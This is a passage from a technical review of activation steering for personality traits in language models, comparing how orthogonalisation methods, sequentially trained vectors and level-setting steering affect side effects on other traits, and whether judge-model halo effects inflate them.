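In April 2026, Blas and colleagues measured side effects in many more models, using a different kind of text. For each trait, they had Llama-3.1-8B write 500 short first-person statements as someone with the trait and 500 as someone without it. They then gave each statement to the model being steered as its own reply to "Tell me about yourself", and used half the difference between the two average activations as the steering vector. One unit of strength therefore moves an activation from the midpoint of the two averages to one of them, which makes strengths comparable across layers.

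They raised the steering strength until the text stopped being fluent. In open-ended answers, this kind of vector had the strongest effect in 89.5% of comparisons with five alternatives, four of them based on probes. It also beat a strong prompting method in 11 of 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering had little effect on one small Gemma model, so the analysis of side effects covers the other 13.

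Blas and colleagues raised the steering strength for each trait from zero to the best setting for that trait, and scored all five traits at every step. They then correlated the steered trait's scores with those of every other trait. From these correlations they calculated an overall "leakage", which was, for example, 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

The paper describes leakage as how far the other traits move per unit of steering, but it calculates leakage from correlations, which don't measure the size of a change. If the steered trait rises from 2 to 5 while another rises from 3.00 to 3.05, both in straight lines, the correlation is 1. The calculation also uses only trends that are roughly straight, so every individual correlation is at least 0.5 in size. Leakage then depends mostly on whether steering up and steering down push the other trait in opposite directions, as they should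 if the traits are linked. A value of 0.7 is evidence of consistent side effects, but they could be small.

The signs of the correlations are more informative. Blas and colleagues checked four links between traits that are predicted by Stability and Plasticity, two factors of human personality. A model passed only if steering either trait in a pair, up or down, moved the other trait in the predicted direction.

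| Link | Models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness with conscientiousness | 10 of 13 |
| Agreeableness with low neuroticism | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion with openness | 4 of 13 |
| Conscientiousness with low neuroticism | 1 of 13 |

No model showed all four links, and Blas and colleagues correctly conclude that the patterns differ from the human ones. But the test is strict. If the signs were random and independent, a model would pass any one link about one time in 16. The models passed 24 times out of 52.

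The link between extraversion and openness is surprisingly weak, given that this pair has the largest cosine in the BIG5-CHAT matrix (0.68) and ties for the largest correlation in people. This supports the suspicion that the high cosine is partly due to the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. Conscientiousness and low neuroticism are also closely linked in people, and PERSONA's "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, but only one model showed that link.

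### Ways to remove an overlap

The obvious way to prevent side effects is to alter the vectors until they no longer overlap. The openness and extraversion vectors, for example, overlap with a cosine of 0.68, so they are 47 degrees apart. Researchers have several methods for removing the overlap, which produce different vectors.

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation changes only the second vector. If openness comes first, extraversion rotates 43 degrees away from it. Reversing the order rotates openness instead, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

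Symmetric orthogonalisation, also called Löwdin's method, treats the vectors equally. If D is the matrix whose rows are the original unit vectors and G is the matrix of their cosines, the new vectors are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

The two vectors start 47.2 degrees apart, and each turns outwards by 21.4 degrees until they are 90 degrees apart. This gives the set of orthogonal unit vectors closest to the original set. Each new vector has a cosine of cos 21.4° = 0.93 with its own original. But it is only 47.2 + 21.4 = 68.6 degrees from the other trait's original, a cosine of 0.37.

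| Method | Cosine with own original | Cosine with the other's original | Cosine between the new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gram-Schmidt, first vector | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Gram-Schmidt, second vector | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Löwdin, both vectors | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Each vector turned away from the other's original | 0.73 | 0 | −0.68 |

If the original directions control the traits, the third column of this table, rather than the fourth, shows the side effects of steering. Löwdin's method only halves the movement along the other trait's direction. Gram-Schmidt removes it when steering the second trait but leaves all of it when steering the first. Removing it for both means turning each vector 43 degrees away from the other's original, which gives the new vectors a cosine of −0.68 with each other. Vectors that isolate overlapping traits are therefore not orthogonal,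 even in a completely linear model.

### Six versions of the same vectors

Bhandari and colleagues tested the remedy directly in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, which they published in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026. They took mean-difference vectors from BIG5-CHAT for Llama-3-8B and Ministral 8B and prepared six versions:

- the vectors without changes
- a "soft whitening", which is Löwdin's method with G mixed with the identity matrix so that some overlap should remain
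- Gram-Schmidt
- selective removal, which subtracts the shared part only for pairs with a cosine above 0.5
- half removal, which subtracts half of the shared part for the same pairs
- Löwdin's method in full

Everything else stayed the same, including the layers and steering strength. The steered models answered interview questions based on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Each effect is the average rating when steering up minus the average when steering down, so it can range from −4 to 4.

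This is the result for Llama with Löwdin's vectors, whose cosines are zero. Each column shows how steering one trait changed all five ratings:

| Rating | Steering openness | Steering conscientiousness | Steering extraversion | Steering agreeableness | Steering neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.90** | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | **2.89** | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
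| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | **3.00** | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | **3.67** | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | **3.25** |

Steering openness changes extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changes openness. The effects between two traits are also unequal. Steering agreeableness raises extraversion by 2.44, while steering extraversion raises agreeableness by 1.25. The cosine between two trait directions is the same whichever trait is steered, so it can't explain this difference on its own.

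Removing the overlap barely reduced the side effects. In Llama, the largest side effect of steering a trait averaged 3.1 points with the original vectors and 2.9 with Löwdin's. In Ministral, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. The intended effect in Llama stayed at an average of 3.1. Ministral's neuroticism score hardly changed with any version of its neuroticism vector. Löwdin's version changed neuroticism by −0.13 and extraversion by −1.13.

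Bhandari and colleagues publish all the side effects for every version except the original vectors. The last two columns of the table below compare the average change in the other four traits with the average change in the steered trait. The Ministral column leaves out neuroticism steering because it didn't work.

| Version | Largest cosine left (Llama) | Signal retained (Llama) | Side effects relative to main effect, Llama | Same, Ministral |
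|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft whitening | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 71% | 68% |
| Gram-Schmidt | 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 | 54% | 63% |
| Selective removal | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 74% | 70% |
| Half removal | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 76% | 71% |
| Löwdin | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 69% | 69% |

Soft whitening should have left some overlap, but its figures for cosine and retention are the same as Löwdin's. The two versions seem to have used the same vectors, so the differences between their side effects, up to 0.25 points in Llama and 0.33 in Ministral, are probably noise. The decimals suggest that most averages come from only eight to ten answers, the number of questionnaire items for the steered trait. Smaller differences between versions therefore mean very little.

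Gram-Schmidt reduced the side effects most, although Bhandari and colleagues conclude that it destroys the meaning of the traits. In Llama, using Gram-Schmidt vectors to steer traits "up" lowered extraversion by 3.13 points and conscientiousness by 3.00. Subtracting an overlap can't reverse a vector, because what remains never has a negative cosine with the original. But standard software for QR decomposition, the method Bhandari and colleagues name, can return a vector with its sign flipped. A retention of −1.00 is what a flipped first vector would give.

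With the signs corrected, Gram-Schmidt kept the full effect on both traits. Raising conscientiousness by 3.0 points then changed neuroticism by only 0.1, compared with −2.9 for the original vector, though it also lowered extraversion by 2.3. Selective removal likewise cut the effect of extraversion on neuroticism from −3.1 to 0.1. These are single results from a handful of answers, but they suggest that changing a vector can remove a particular side effect if the change rotates the vector far enough.

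A flipped sign might also help explain the group's earlier finding that strict orthogonality substantially reduced steering. Löwdin's method caused no such reduction in the later experiments. But the earlier paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it used the same software routine.

Bhandari and colleagues also report that removing the overlap makes the text less fluent. On a five-point scale, fluency for openness fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. Extraversion had the largest drop, with soft whitening, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. But the figures from before the removal come from the earlier paper, and text steered for openness was no less fluent with Löwdin's vectors than with half removal, which changes the vectors much less. Another difference between the two papers could have caused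 the decline.

### Why a zero cosine need not isolate a trait

This is partly because Löwdin's method changes the vectors as little as possible. Applied to the five-trait matrix from the earlier paper, it gives a new openness vector that has a cosine of 0.89 with the old openness vector, 0.35 with the old extraversion vector and −0.19 with the old neuroticism vector. If a model responds to the old directions, steering it with the new openness vector will still make it more extraverted and less neurotic.

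But this can't be the whole explanation. The cosine with the old neuroticism vector shrinks from −0.48 to −0.19, so the side effect on neuroticism should shrink by about 60%. In Llama it shrank by only 14%, from −3.5 to −3.0. Llama's own cosines may differ from the printed ones, and its retention figures suggest that its vectors overlap somewhat more, but 14% is far below 60%.

The vectors that Bhandari and colleagues added may not have been orthogonal either. If they projected the vectors onto a few leading components after orthogonalising them, the projection brought back some of the overlap. The root-mean-square cosine between five vectors must be at least 0.41 in three dimensions and at least 0.25 in four. Measuring the cosines between the vectors as added would show whether they were orthogonal.

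Later layers can also bring an overlap back. Suppose two steering vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, and the next layer triples the first coordinate. They become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of

(9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

This layer is linear, but real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the effect of one vector can depend on whether another is active. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of safety in models with assigned personalities, found an average cosine between trait vectors of only about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. But combining traits in Qwen3.5-9B had effects that the paper's linear account didn't capture.

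*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that Gram-Schmidt had a negligible effect on behaviour. This is less surprising for the Big Five, whose vectors had little overlap to remove. If every pair of vectors has the same cosine, the reported effective rank of 97% implies a cosine of 0.13 or 0.29, depending on how the figure is interpreted. Gram-Schmidt would then turn the last of the five vectors, the one it changes most, by only about 13 or 25 degrees. The ad hoc trait list had more overlap to remove, so the negligible change there is stronger evidence that changing the vectors' geometry need not change behaviour.

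### Training each vector to tolerate the others

Hoppe and colleagues' method, sequential adaptive steering, addresses interference while training the vectors instead of correcting them afterwards. They train the first trait's probe as usual. They train the second on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by a random amount along the first vector. The third probe's training data include shifts along the first two vectors, and so on.

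The random shifts make the earlier trait's direction less reliable for predicting the new trait, so the new probe puts less weight on it. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions and, without the shifts, the second probe would have a component of 0.68 along the first vector. If the random shifts have three times the ordinary variance, that component drops to 0.68 / (1 + 3) = 0.17. The method therefore resembles a partial Gram-Schmidt, and its result also depends on the order of the traits. An advantage is that the probe learns from the first vector's effects on activations at the later layer, including nonlinear effects.

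Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with the same target as in their layer comparison, which was to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness. GPT-4 scored short answers to a 44-item questionnaire from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and a large increase usually means the text is becoming incoherent.

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
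|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The vectors trained separately nearly tripled perplexity while barely changing the traits. The vectors trained in sequence moved all three traits in the intended direction with less damage, and scores on two general tests stayed at 0.32 (TruthfulQA) and 0.64 (HellaSwag).

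Hoppe and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower overlap and to training on shifted activations. The second cause looks more important. With the reported BIG5-CHAT cosines, adding unit vectors for extraversion, neuroticism and low agreeableness would move the activation only 0.30 along extraversion, but 1.10 along neuroticism and 1.31 along low agreeableness. Overlap should therefore have weakened the effect on extraversion and strengthened the effects on the other two. Instead, the separately trained vectors achieved less than 30% of the sequential method's change on every trait. This is consistent with the later probes failing because the earlier vectors had pushed the activations outside the range those probes were trained on.

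Training a probe on unshifted activations and then removing its overlap by Gram-Schmidt would separate the two causes. The table also covers only the three target traits. Openness and conscientiousness appear only in a radar chart, so the size of the side effects on them is hard to judge.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* extracts one direction for the whole target combination of traits instead of combining separate vectors. It then measures how much of that direction the single-trait directions can explain. This approach makes sense if traits interact, but every new personality profile needs its own direction.

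### Setting a level instead of adding a vector

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, studied interference with traits outside the Big Five, such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. Their main measure, which requires no judge, is how much more strongly Llama 2 7B Chat favours the answer that shows the trait in two-choice questions.

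They change the steering step as well as the vectors. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas theirs moves each activation to a chosen level:

x′ = x + (t − u · x) u

Here u is a trait's unit vector and t is the target level along it. If the activation is already at that level, it doesn't change. When two traits overlap, setting the second partly undoes the first, so the order matters. The orthogonal version solves for both levels together, so the order doesn't matter. Despite its name, it still moves the activation along combinations of the original, overlapping vectors.

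To measure interference, Ogasawara and colleagues varied the strength of a second trait and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score. The results for wealth-seeking show how much of the interference remains when the vectors hardly overlap:

| Second trait | Cosine with wealth-seeking | Ordinary steering | Orthogonal level-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
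| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Accepting correction | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Favouring short-term reward | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

As the cosine falls from 0.73 to 0.03, interference under ordinary steering falls by only about a quarter. Strong steering with almost any vector may disturb the answers somewhat. Testing random vectors would show how much of the 0.57 this explains.

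Setting a level seems to reduce interference more than orthogonalising does. Across ten pairings of strongly overlapping traits, interference averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the orthogonal version. Setting a level without orthogonalising averaged 0.67, with 0.98 when the measured trait came first and 0.36 when it came second. Adding orthogonalisation made interference equal in the two orders but didn't lower the average. It did somewhat widen the range over which the researchers could move one trait while pushing the other up.

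The results were less consistent in Qwen3-8B. The orthogonal method gave a wider range than ordinary steering when the second trait was steered down (0.69 compared with 0.54), but a narrower one when that trait was steered up (0.38 compared with 0.62).

Ogasawara and colleagues' most practical example is a model that should be warm but not sycophantic. Unsteered, the model chose the sycophantic answer 85% of the time and the warm one 61.5%. Ordinary steering to decrease sycophancy and increase warmth lowered sycophancy to 51.5%, but it also lowered warmth to 30%. With the orthogonal method, sycophancy was again 51.5% and warmth was 43%, still well below its unsteered level. They suspect that some of the examples used to compute the vectors show both traits, which is the same problem as the spillover in BIG5-CHAT.

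### Could the judge be responsible?

A judge model may rate a friendly answer as both sociable and kind, even if steering changed only one of those traits. This is the halo effect, which also occurs in human ratings, and the scores would look the same as if steering had changed both traits.

Bhandari and colleagues' results are the most vulnerable to a judge that rates traits from a general impression. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer on all five traits, although the questions apparently concerned only the steered one. An answer about art contains little evidence of whether the speaker is organised, so the judge may rely on its general impression of the answer. In Llama, 18 of the 20 side effects with Löwdin's vectors link the desirable ends of two traits, and in Ministral all 20 do. Fluency could strengthen the impression. Answers scored 4.4 for fluency when openness was steered up and 2.8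 when it was steered down, and a judge may well rate clumsy text lower on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

General approval can't explain everything, however. Steering conscientiousness up in Llama lowered extraversion by 1.11, but general approval should have raised it. The effect of approval would also have to be extremely strong for a change in openness alone to produce side effects of 3 points.

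The other experiments are less vulnerable to halo. Ogasawara and colleagues found interference in the model's own answer choices, with no judge involved. Blas and colleagues scored their sweeps with small classifiers trained on the same statements that produced the vectors. Halo doesn't affect these classifiers, but if the "agreeable" statements also sound conscientious, both the vector and the classifier will pick that up. In Hoppe and colleagues' test, the judge compared each sentence with its own questionnaire item, which should reduce halo, though it was given all 44 sentences at once.

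PERSONA's small side effects are evidence that a judge can distinguish some traits. Feng and colleagues also had three human experts rate 200 answers, and the experts' average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91. But the experts scored each answer only for the trait being steered, so a judge could still score compassion accurately while overrating how organised compassionate answers are.

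Researchers could measure halo directly by having people write answers with every combination of traits, such as kind and disorganised or rude and careful. If the judge rates the kind answers as more organised when the writers kept organisation constant, the difference is halo, and researchers can subtract it from the steering results. Asking the judge to rate each trait in a separate call, with the option to say the text gives no evidence, should reduce halo. Using several judge models would help less than using several human raters, because the models may have learned the same associations from similar text.

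A stronger check would use choices that need no rating. For instance, after steering openness, researchers could ask the model whether it would rather spend the evening at a party or alone, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. If the preference for the party rises as much as the judge's extraversion score implies, the side effect is in the model and not just in the judge's ratings.
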